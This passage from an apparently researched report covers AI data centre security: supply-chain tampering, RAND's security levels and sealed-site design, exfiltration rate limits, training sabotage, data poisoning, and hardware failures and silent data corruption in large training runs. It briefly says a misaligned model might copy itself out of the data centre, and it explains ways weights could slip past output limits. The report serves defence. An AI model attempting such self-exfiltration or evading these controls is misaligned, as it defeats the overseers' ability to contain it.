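Someone may also tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. In the best-documented case, US National Security Agency staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance devices and sent the equipment on to its buyers, according to an internal document from 2010 that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. Counterfeiting is also well documented. In 2024 an American court sentenced a Florida businessman to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco equipment, some of which reached the US military. He did it for money, but his customers' checks had failed to catch the fakes.

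Other claims remain unproven. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to motherboards made by Supermicro, a large server manufacturer. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied the allegation, and the regulator published no evidence.

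Buyers have several ways to look for tampering, and each misses something.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Firmware the manufacturer did not approve | Flaws in approved firmware, a stolen signing key, added hardware |
| Attestation | Fake chips, and changed firmware or settings on a genuine one | Anything the chip does not measure, such as an interposer |
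| Physical inspection | Added or substituted parts | Changes inside a chip, and servers that nobody opens |
| Component records | Wrong serial numbers, gaps in a shipment's history | False records, or a genuine part that someone has altered |

Inspecting a sample works much less well against tampering than against theft. As calculated earlier, if 1% of a site's chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But a spy may need to alter only one server, and if that server is among 10,000, inspecting 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. A buyer worried about a capable attacker would have to inspect every server that will hold valuable weights, then guard them all until installation.

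## RAND's security levels and its design for a sealed data centre

The protection a data centre needs depends on who might attack it, since locks that stop a thief may not stop a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale that rates a site's defences by the attackers they could withstand. In August 2026 it published a design for a data centre at the top of the scale, which protects an AI model by isolating it from nearly everything, including much of what makes it useful.

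### Why a stolen model is a safety problem

A developer that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, ban customers who misuse it and withdraw it. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that thieves can also retrain the copy to remove its built-in safeguards. The developer can't recall the file, because anyone who has it can make more copies.

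Using a stolen model costs far less than creating one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief with the weights would also need to know the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND counted at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

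Theft of a model matters most when the model has a dangerous ability that no public model has yet, and less when anyone can download a model that is almost as good.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, that a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the data centre. Most defences against foreign spies would also help against this, but the draft does not yet include any measures designed specifically for it.

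### The five levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
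| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

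Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues compare an attack that SL5 is meant to stop with the work of 1,000 experts over several years, on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's definition requires only that a system could "plausibly" stop most such attacks, so one that meets SL5 could still be breached.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking them all would be 25% at SL3, 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5. But a bribed administrator with access to several layers could defeat them together.

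The upper levels rest on weaker evidence than the lower ones. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state.

### Where the leading developers stand

Companies publish little about their security, partly because attackers would read it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one of the clearer statements, from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop most attackers, including criminal gangs, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". That is close to SL3. The standard did not cover a state that targeted Anthropic specifically, and the company expected to need a higher standard later.

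Anthropic also describes confidential inference, which uses confidential computing, as part of its defence against the attackers in RAND's report. TEE.fail showed the limits of that protection. Both of Anthropic's statements describe its aims, so they are poor evidence of how well its defences work.

Thiergart helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, the industry group behind the draft standard. In May 2025 she estimated, as an outsider, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report on protecting research secrets, is less specific. It says the measures at lower levels match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing".

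The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, consulted 21 security experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which concludes that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Developers have probably improved since Thiergart's estimate, but none has publicly shown that it meets SL5.

Better evidence would require independent audits. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needs, and audit methods for AI companies came seventh. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits.

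### Inside the sealed data centre

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that a site at that level can be built today with proven technologies. The two statements are compatible because the new design has a narrower purpose. The earlier report considered models that customers reach over the internet, whereas the sealed site has very limited connections and only runs models that have finished training. Nobody has yet tested the complete system, and RAND still recommends detailed design and a prototype.

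The design first divides the site into separate zones. If one zone receives requests and another holds the weights, an intruder who takes over the first still has to cross a boundary to reach the second. Separation requires extra equipment and adds a delay at each crossing.

One-way links called data diodes carry data between zones. A typical diode has a light source at one end and a detector at the other, so no software fault can make it run backwards. A diode that brings requests in therefore cannot carry weights out. But the receiving end cannot report missing data, so the sender has to transmit extra data in case of errors. Users also need answers, so the site must still have some way to send data out.

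RAND wants engineers to verify the protocols between zones formally, which means proving mathematically that a system follows its rules for every possible input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. One rule might be that no message leaving the weights' zone exceeds a certain length. RAND keeps features to a minimum because such proofs can take a great deal of work. Researchers spent roughly 20 person-years on a proof for seL4, an operating system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, although AI is reducing the effort required. A proof covers only the rules that engineers thought to write, so an answer of the permitted length could still hide a few bits of the weights in its choice of words.

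Because the software is fixed, intruders have fewer chances to install their own, but the operator cannot quickly add a better model or repair a newly discovered flaw. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a study of how to protect an AI site from a state attacker, describes a similar design with fixed software, no networking and tight limits on what anyone can bring in.

Few people are allowed into the sealed data centre, which makes it harder to steal a disk or attach a device like the one used in the TEE.fail attack, but also makes repairs slower. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, reports that hardware at large AI sites fails daily and sometimes hourly. The operator of a sealed site could leave failed chips in place and rely on spares, but would have to buy more chips at the start.

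The design's biggest drawback is that a model in a sealed data centre could not browse the web or work as an agent on a customer's computers. RAND accepts that these limits rule out general use and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Emergency response seems a doubtful use for a sealed data centre. Comer and Young's design allows for delays and intermittent service. RAND's design is meant to protect a model's confidentiality and integrity, but has no similar goal for availability. An ambulance service that used a sealed site would need another way to work when the site was down.

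### How quickly the weights could leave

If an intruder gets past the other defences, the speed of the outgoing link determines how long it takes to steal the model. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues want hardware to limit that speed, so that a theft would take too long to be practical even if nobody detected it. Transferring a file of *S* bytes at *B* bits per second takes 8*S*/*B* seconds. Two terabytes (TB) is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s).

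| Size of file | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 185 days |
| 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 100 GB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 9 days |

A theft that takes 185 days gives the operator half a year to notice. The developer may also replace the model in that time, leaving the thief with part of an outdated one.

A limit of 1 Mbit/s still allows useful work. If a token is about four bytes, the link can carry roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough to send answers to about 600 people at once, with each person receiving 50 tokens per second. That might suit a government department or a research team.

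A commercial site sends out far more data. The 100 MW site used in earlier estimates earns about $75 a second. If its customers pay $10 per million tokens, it sends 7.5 million tokens a second, or 240 Mbit/s. A limit high enough for this traffic would let a 2 TB model out in under 19 hours. A thief who used the whole link would block the paying customers and soon be noticed, but one who used 1% of it could take the model in 77 days.

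This may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly in 2024 about limiting output. Some called it extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Either view can be right, depending on the site. Operators can lower the limit by keeping more data inside the data centre, for example by sending out only the model's final answer without its reasoning.

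Even a strict limit fails in several situations:

- **The file is small.** Thieves can also shrink a large file. If the 2 TB file uses two bytes for each weight, rounding each one to half a byte would reduce it to 500 GB and the theft to 46 days, at some cost in quality.
- **The model runs at several sites.** If ten sites each had a 1 Mbit/s link, an attacker who controlled all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in under 19 days.
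- **The secret is an idea.** RAND notes that someone can pass on some research insights in a short conversation, and a 10-kilobyte file of code would leave in less than a tenth of a second at 1 Mbit/s.
- **The weights leave on a disk.** An insider who carries a 2 TB drive out of the building in ten minutes moves data about 27 times as fast as a 1 Gbit/s link.

The limit must also cover every route out of the building, including the servers' management network. IAPS still considers weights unusually easy to defend, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers.

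### Standards written for other buildings

Existing security standards give operators of AI data centres only partial guidance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, with the needs of sites that train frontier models. It finds that many of the rules still apply, but that they were written for other kinds of buildings.

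Ordinary security focuses on traffic entering and leaving a data centre. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between the chips, too fast for the usual inspection tools. Existing standards also have too little on checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model. The foundation recommends that operators strictly control access to checkpoint storage and treat the management network as one of their most sensitive systems. It would add AI rules to the existing standards rather than write new ones.

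IAPS recommends that governments create a standard for AI data centres, fund research into neglected defences, set up a system for sharing reports on attacks and near misses, and move the supply of key components out of China. The research would include ways to stop attackers from measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to learn secrets.

Work on the first recommendation has begun. The SL5 Task Force published its draft in March 2026, and in July NIST published a draft analysis by Guo and Tomlinson that is meant to lead to guidelines. The NIST draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the staff and the supply chain to separate work, so it does not yet address many of the weaknesses that matter most to a physical attacker.

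### Building security in before it is needed

The main objection to the highest levels is that they would slow research. The SL5 draft puts the weights in isolated areas called weight enclaves, where all code must be tested and digitally signed before it can run. Thiergart warns that secrecy rules as strict as those of US intelligence programmes would make AI companies far less productive. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

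The draft reduces the burden by moving experiments that don't need the weights outside the enclaves. It would still make training across several sites very difficult. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft already links distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train models together, but under the draft, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. Carrying 2 TB by van once a day averages 185 Mbit/s, but daily deliveries are too infrequent for synchronous training, which exchanges results every few seconds.

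Developers also have to decide early, because shielded rooms, secure entrances and tamper-resistant chips can take years to plan and obtain. IAPS argues that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. Guo and Tomlinson agree that it lowers the cost of later repairs. None of them says how much cheaper it is, and whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on how likely the developer is to need the security.

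Suppose that building a site like Colossus 2 to SL5 adds $0.9 billion to its cost, and that adding the security later costs twice as much and closes the site for three months. At the revenue rate used earlier, the closure would cost about $5.7 billion, bringing the total for retrofitting to $7.5 billion. Building the security in from the start would then make financial sense if the chance of needing it were above 12%. If the extra work also delayed the opening by a month, at a cost of $1.9 billion, the threshold would rise to 37%. These costs are invented, but they show that the case for building security in from the start is much weaker if it delays construction.

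It also does not prevent slower research, because the rules hold researchers back no matter when the security was installed. The SL5 Task Force proposes preparing the buildings and equipment now, so that a developer can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This seems a sensible compromise, but before the switch a spy could still steal a model or plant a tampered component in the building for later use.

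Developers may still decline to pay for it. A company that accepts the delay could lose ground to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Gekker and colleagues therefore call for public investment in security that companies cannot justify commercially.

### Sabotage of training

A rival state may prefer damaging a model to stealing it. RAND's 2024 levels cover only theft, so a site could meet SL5 and still be vulnerable to sabotage. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more attractive as countries' AI abilities become more equal and AI does more of the research, because even a short setback could then decide who leads.

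A saboteur who made a 100 MW site just 5% less productive would cost its owner about $10 million a month, and the owner might mistake the sabotage for a software problem. The saboteur could instead poison the training data.

Limits on outgoing data do not prevent data poisoning, because the poisoned data comes in from outside. The SL5 draft proposes holding new data in an isolated area until software and human reviewers have checked it, but says that current methods cannot reliably detect a sophisticated attack. People can read only a small sample of the data. If an attacker hid 250 poisoned documents among a billion, reviewers who read a million at random would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and they would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

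Checkpoints are easier to protect. An operator can record a hash of each one on a separate system and check the file against it before restarting, which would reveal any later change. A checkpoint can already be damaged when its hash is recorded, so the operator also needs to keep older ones. If someone discovered the sabotage after six weeks, returning a 100 MW run to a clean checkpoint would waste computing worth nearly $280 million.

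That cost also makes operators reluctant to stop a run on suspicion alone. Chips fail so often at large sites that a crash or strange result usually has an innocent cause, so operators could mistake careful sabotage for an ordinary fault.

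## Hardware failures in long training runs: Llama 3 and its successors

Training a large model takes weeks, and on a cluster of thousands of chips something breaks every few hours. In 2024 Meta published a detailed record of the failures that interrupted the training of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights. Some larger runs have since lost a smaller share of their time to failures, mainly because operators have learned to recover faster. The hardest faults to handle are those where a chip keeps running but returns wrong results.

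### What stopped Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. The run stopped 466 times over 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected and came every 186 minutes on average.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 17% |
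| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

Meta's table attributes 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs but lists this share as 30.1% instead of 35%. Correcting the error raises the share caused by all GPU problems from the 58.7% Meta reports to 64%. Only three interruptions came from power supplies, all of which were inside servers.

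One failed GPU could stop the whole run, but Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and its staff had to do significant work by hand only three times. Midday heat also slowed the chips, so throughput varied by 1–2% between day and night.

### Larger and later runs

A later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had fewer failures for its size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, the job stopped about every 2.6 hours, only slightly more often than Llama 3 did on half as many chips. The share of interruptions caused by faulty GPUs fell from 35% to 7%, because Meta had fixed particular faults and removed malfunctioning chips more aggressively. Memory became the largest cause, at 23%. The job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training,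 so it lost about five to eight minutes per interruption.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 of its own TPU chips, in more than one data centre. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks for debugging. Roughly 89% of the run therefore went into new work.

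A smaller run can still lose a larger share of its time. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days and had to recover the run 103 times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that 77% of the time contributed to the finished model. Other uses of the cluster took up 1.7 days of the run. Reflection restarted with a set of fixes for the last fifth of the training steps, and the share rose to 92.3%.

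*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, gives the usual rule that a cluster's time between failures is inversely proportional to its number of chips. This assumes that chips fail at the same rate in clusters of any size, but in practice the rate varies a great deal. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with only 1,024 GPUs. The last column below gives the chips' combined running time per interruption, in years.

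| Job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Chip-years per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Meta job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta's figure for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

Per chip, the small Meta job failed about ten times as often as the 32,000-GPU job. The 18-minute figure for 100,000 GPUs is also surprisingly short, since a cluster of that size would fail about every 50 minutes at the 32,000-GPU job's per-chip rate. The network between buildings adds parts that can break, which might account for some of the difference, but Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference.

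### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more often leaves less work to repeat after a failure, but the saves themselves take time. Suppose that each save stops training for a time *s*, the operator saves at intervals of *t*, and failures come on average once every *M*. Saving uses a share *s*/*t* of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it wastes *t*/2, which is a share *t*/(2*M*) of the time. The total share lost is

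*s*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*).

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means *s*/*t*² = 1/(2*M*). The best interval is therefore

*t* = √(2*sM*),

and the share lost at that interval is √(2*s*/*M*). Each restart also takes a time *r*, which adds a share *r*/*M*.

For Llama 3, the mean time between failures, *M*, was 186 minutes. If each save pauses training for one minute, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes, and about 10% of training time is lost. Meta lost less than 10% in total, including restarts, so each save probably paused training for less than a minute. A cluster with eight times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip would fail every 23 minutes on average.

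| GPUs | Time to save | Time to restart | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeating | Lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 19 minutes | 10% | 3% |
| 131,072 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 29% | 22% |
| 131,072 | 5 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 8.5% | 22% |
| 131,072 | 5 seconds | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 8.5% | 4% |

The share of time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the share lost to restarts grows in direct proportion to the number of chips. Fast recovery therefore matters most on a very large cluster that already saves quickly. At the revenue rate used earlier, losing 22% of a 100 MW site's time to restarts would waste computing worth about $43 million a month.

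Developers can already save a run's state with very little slowdown. Reflection's software copies the state into each server's ordinary memory while training continues, then writes it to storage in the background. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that saves after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%.

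The formulas are accurate only when the average gap between failures is much longer than the time needed to save and recover. They add up losses that partly overlap, so they overstate the total when failures are frequent. For the 131,072-chip cluster with one-minute saves, an exact calculation with random failures gives a loss of 27%, compared with 29% from the formulas. If a restart took as long as the average gap between failures, the formulas would give a loss of 100%, although some gaps would still be long enough for the run to make progress.

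A more serious omission is the long time a restarted run may take to regain full speed. After a typical restart, Beam took 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step and about 50 more to reach 95% of normal speed. The run crashed again before fully recovering 19 times. This is about as often as expected by chance, since failures every 4.7 hours would interrupt about a fifth of hour-long recoveries. The slow recoveries reduced Beam's average speed by about a seventh, on top of the 23% of time already lost. Overall, the cluster did about two thirds of the work it could have done at full speed without stopping.

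The formulas also hold only if the last checkpoint survives. ByteDance keeps copies in the memory and on the disks of other machines in the cluster, because they load faster from there than from remote storage. This protects against the loss of a few machines, but a site-wide power failure would erase the copies in memory and make the disks unreachable until the power returned. Reflection had several power problems that disabled all its machines at once, so a checkpoint at another site is still worth keeping.

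### Finding and replacing a broken machine

Recovery starts with finding the fault. ByteDance's software checks each machine every few seconds for problems such as overheating, memory errors and lost network connections. If a check clearly identifies a bad machine, the software stops the job and removes that machine. Network connections often recover on their own, so the software waits for a second alert before removing a machine over a lost connection.

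If the checks find nothing, the software runs more thorough tests, then restarts the job. If that fails, it returns to an earlier version of the training code, because engineers change the code during a run and sometimes introduce bugs. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing machines that failed a check fixed 33% of failures, restarting fixed 23% and undoing a code change fixed 9%.

A job that hangs is harder to diagnose. One chip stalls without reporting an error, the others wait for it, and all of them look equally stuck. The standard communication software waits 30 or 60 minutes before timing out, which is longer than the 131,072-chip cluster would normally run between failures. Meta built a tool that identifies which chips the others are waiting for. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of them.

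ByteDance compares what the program is doing on every machine and removes the whole group containing any machines that differ from the rest, without waiting to find the exact cause. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of testing showed that two were defective. Setting aside four healthy machines for a few days wastes far less computing time than keeping thousands idle during the search for the fault.

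Replacements come from a pool of spare machines that have already passed their tests and loaded the software. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, assuming that machines fail independently. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a job on 1,200 servers would need seven spares, less than 1% of the cluster, to cover 99% of days. Repaired machines also need checking before they return to work. Reflection tests each one under heavy load for at least two hours.

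With spares ready, Meta no longer has to wait up to five minutes for its scheduling system to restart the whole job. But the GPUs still have to reconnect with one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds normally. In total, Meta's recovery at 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes.

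### Continuing with fewer chips

The best way to shorten these stops is to keep most of the chips running when one fails. When a chip failed during the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's software dropped the block of chips around it and continued at about 97% of normal throughput. Each failure delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. At three failures an hour, ten-minute stops would have wasted half of the run.

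Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar method on 98,000 GPUs in four buildings. They split the GPUs into 12 groups, each with its own full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 keep training. The failed group later copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

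Both percentages are calculated from a rate of one failure every 18 minutes and one short test at full scale. The 44% leaves out the work a run repeats after each failure, so the older method would do somewhat worse. The 80% assumes that each failure stops all the groups for three minutes. In the test, training stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned, which would lower the figure to about 72%. Ninety seconds of the stoppage came from a bug and from software that smooths power swings, as the filler described by Ardestani and colleagues does. Salpekar and colleagues have found solutions to both problems but have not repeated the test. The new method helps less when failures are rarer. With a failure every 50 minutes, the older method would reach 80%, before counting repeated work, and the new one 93%.

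Dropping a group means the model learns from less data in some steps. In trials on 256 GPUs, this caused brief fluctuations but no lasting difference in the model's error or its coding scores. Salpekar and colleagues accept that such small trials may not predict what happens at full scale.

In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method, each group of chips trains on its own and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, without waiting for groups that are slow or broken. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year, a single group that could continue on fewer chips did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for 16 groups. Google's physical experiments used only thousands of chips. If the method works at full scale, developers could also spread a training run over distant sites more easily, which would make them less dependent on any one building.

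Reinforcement learning, a newer kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, is easier to keep going when hardware fails. About 80% of the hardware in Beam's main reinforcement learning run was producing these attempts, and Reflection's software could usually replace a failed machine there without stopping weight updates. Only about 16% of failures required restarting the whole job. Of 99 recorded failures, 89 were resolved automatically.

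### When a chip gives the wrong answer

Silent data corruption often comes from silicon defects, according to Meta (2025). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that heavy training workloads can expose defects in chips that passed factory tests.

At each training step, the chips combine their results and every copy of the model applies the same update, so one wrong result can affect all the copies. Comparing the copies may not reveal the error, because they all contain it.

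Google looks for corruption by repeating calculations. If a measurement from a training step looks suspicious, its software immediately runs the step again and compares each chip's intermediate results from the two runs, which should be identical if the chip is healthy. This usually identifies a faulty chip within minutes, whereas on earlier training runs the search could take many hours.

To find faulty machines, ByteDance runs the same small model on the same data on every machine and removes any machine whose answer differs. If all the answers match, it repeats part of the real job on groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The engineers first test six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group containing machines 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six. The group with remainder 1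 (machines 1, 7, 13 and 19) fails, so the fault is in machine 13, the only machine in both failing groups. The method needs only two rounds of tests, but it assumes that one machine is at fault and that the error appears again. A fault that comes and goes can escape both tests, and ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find one.

The published rates count only the errors that someone noticed.

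| Run | Detected corruption |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 interruptions in 54 days |
| Earlier Gemini training | An estimated one event every week or two |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 37 interruptions, traced to seven servers; includes other numerical errors |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one step in 6,700 |

The Gemini 2.5 figure comes from steps that Google repeated because they looked suspicious. These were about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware corruption. The rate looks much higher than the others partly because it counts steps rather than interruptions, and one bad chip can corrupt several steps before anyone removes it. The true rate could be higher still, because Google did not check steps that looked normal.

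Meta has the most direct evidence that silent corruption can change how a model behaves. Salpekar and colleagues write that evaluations of the model revealed some of the corruption, so it must have affected the test results, but they do not say which abilities suffered or by how much. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. All 32 were in one "expert", a part of the model that processes only some of its input. Tests that rarely use that expert might miss such damage.

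Laboratory studies have mostly measured the effects on training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that a model's error during training could stay about the same while its weights drifted away from those of a healthy run. Models with different weights can give equally good answers, so drift alone does not prove a change in behaviour. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that faults could also cause brief jumps in the error or lasting changes in the weights. In their tests, repeating the latest training step when an update looked harmful was an effective remedy. The largest model they tested had 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of Meta's.

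The damage a fault does also depends on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into different parts of two small models. Errors made as the models processed text did lasting damage mainly when they affected the calculations that relate words to one another. Extra protection that included repeating those calculations kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. On a 100 MW site, that would cost roughly $3 million to $13 million a month at the earlier revenue rate, so a developer might prefer to repeat only suspicious steps, as Google does.

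The worst case for safety would be a fault that left a model's general abilities intact but weakened a particular behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. A random error seems unlikely to do this without causing other damage, but a saboteur might try to. Developers can reduce the risk by running their safety tests on the exact weights they intend to release, because a test of an earlier checkpoint would miss any later corruption.

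## A battery fire in Daejeon and a cooling failure near Chicago, 2025

Losing a whole room of chips stops a training run that would survive losing a few. In autumn 2025, two data centres failed on that larger scale with no attack or grid fault. A battery fire at a South Korean government site stopped 709 computer systems, some of them for three months. In Illinois, a cooling failure halted one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges for more than ten hours. Neither site was an AI data centre, but AI data centres rely on the same kinds of equipment, and their operators usually have less time to respond when it fails.

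### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs government computer systems at a centre in Daejeon. On 26 September 2025, workers there were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor computer room to the basement. The aim was to keep the batteries away from the computers, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *Directions for AI Government Infrastructure Governance and Innovation* (2026). One battery sparked, and the fire burned out the room.

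State auditors published their findings a year later. The workers had cut the power to only one of the eight battery racks and had not insulated the cables properly, according to Herald Business's *Audit board calls state data centre fire a man-made disaster* (2026). They worked for two firms that were not registered to do electrical work. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) adds that the centre knew outside workers were coming but did not check their licences.

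Early reports focused on the batteries' age. The batteries dated from August 2014 and were more than a year past their recommended ten-year life, according to pv magazine Australia's *South Korea hit by ‘digital Pearl Harbor’* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Police Deploy Lithium Battery Investigators* reports that the supplier had advised replacing them in 2024. Age may have made the fire more likely, but there is better evidence for the unsafe work as a cause.

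Lithium battery fires are hard to put out. An overheated cell breaks down and releases more heat, which sets off the cells next to it, a process called thermal runaway. The cells also produce their own oxygen, and the centre's gas-based fire suppression system did not work on them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Water cools the cells, but the centre's staff asked firefighters not to spray it because it might damage the computers. The staff had not cut the room's power or put up waterproof sheets, although their manual required both. Firefighters began using water at 11:13 pm, three hours after the fire started. The fire burned for almost 22 hours in total.

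Donnellan and colleagues write that the industry now widely regards early smoke detection combined with sprinklers as the best defence against battery fires. But a false alarm can itself stop a data centre. The share of operators blaming fire suppression for their latest damaging outage rose by six percentage points in 2025, though the survey covered 96 operators, so this represents only about six answers.

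The centre had also refused a fire inspection because its computer rooms were a security zone. Herald Business dates the inspection to May 2024, while The Korea Times reports that the fire agency decided on it five months before the fire, which would be April 2025. Fire hazards at a highly secure AI site could go unnoticed for the same reason unless some fire inspectors were given security clearance in advance.

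### Systems without a second copy

All 709 systems at the centre stopped, though the first reports counted only 96 as directly damaged. Lee (2025) reported the government's first forecast for restoring the damaged systems in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, and Bizhankook's *Fire at the National Information Resources Service* gave an early recovery rate. The later dates come from the National AI Strategy Committee.

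| Date (2025) | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Government expects the 96 damaged systems to take up to a month |
| 1 October | About 15% of systems restored |
| 14 November | 693 of 709 systems restored in Daejeon |
| 30 December | Last 16 systems restored after a move to Daegu |

Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used seven of those. For 237 systems, the original data and the backup were in the same room, and the fire destroyed both. The early count of 96 damaged systems must have left out many that had only their storage in that room.

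The worst loss was G-Drive, the interior ministry's online storage for staff files. The centre had excluded it from backups because the data was unstructured and took up too much space. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* puts the permanent loss at 858 terabytes (TB). That much data would fit on 36 hard drives of 24 TB each, and a 10 Gbit/s link could copy it to another city in about eight days. A proper backup system costs more than the drives, but size was a poor reason to have no copy. The lost data would equal about 61 of the 14 TB AI checkpoints described earlier.

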